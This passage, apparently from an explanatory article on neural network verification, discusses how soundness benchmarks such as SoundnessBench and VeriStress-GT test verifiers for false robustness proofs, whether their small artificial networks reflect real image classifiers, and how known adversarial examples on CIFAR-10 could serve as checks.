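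- Otherwise the tool receives the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 15 times as large as the reward for a correct one.

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn full points, but only when the outputs are extremely close to a tie. The reference software also rounds, as the organisers acknowledge, so it may accept a counterexample that would fail in exact arithmetic, and thus reject a mathematically correct proof. That verdict is right for anyone who runs the network with that software, because the misclassification does occur there.

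### Do artificial instances resemble image classifiers?

The networks in these test sets are small or have an unusual structure. Inputs in the original SoundnessBench have at most 75 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In several VeriStress-GT recipes, the scores of all rival classes are zero. Results on such networks may provide little evidence about a CNN7.

The objection matters little for finding bugs, because one false proof shows that a verifier is unsound, however strange the network. Zhou and colleagues compare their approach to fuzzing, in which programmers try to make software fail by giving it artificial inputs. They deliberately kept the networks small because a verifier that times out reveals no bugs. But a particular bug may not affect published scores. The pooling error, for instance, matters only for networks with that type of pooling layer.

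The objection is serious when comparing the strength of verifiers. Troxell and colleagues also ran their five tools on the 30 instances of oval21, where Marabou solved 20, NeuralSAT 18, α,β-CROWN 15, PyRAT 8 and nnenum 3. The order of Marabou and α,β-CROWN was reversed on the 168 VeriStress-GT instances that Marabou can process, where it solved 122 and α,β-CROWN solved 142. Developers whose method does well on mutually exclusive activations still need to show that this difficulty is common in trained classifiers.

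Image benchmarks also contain many known answers that developers could use to test verifiers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, attacks succeed on 1,113 test images that the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* otherwise classifies correctly. A developer can run a verifier on these images with its own attack switched off, and any proof of robustness it reports must be false. Because certified training keeps the bounds tight, even a modest error in them might produce a false proof. The test becomes stricter if the developer reduces the radius for each image until the attack only just succeeds.
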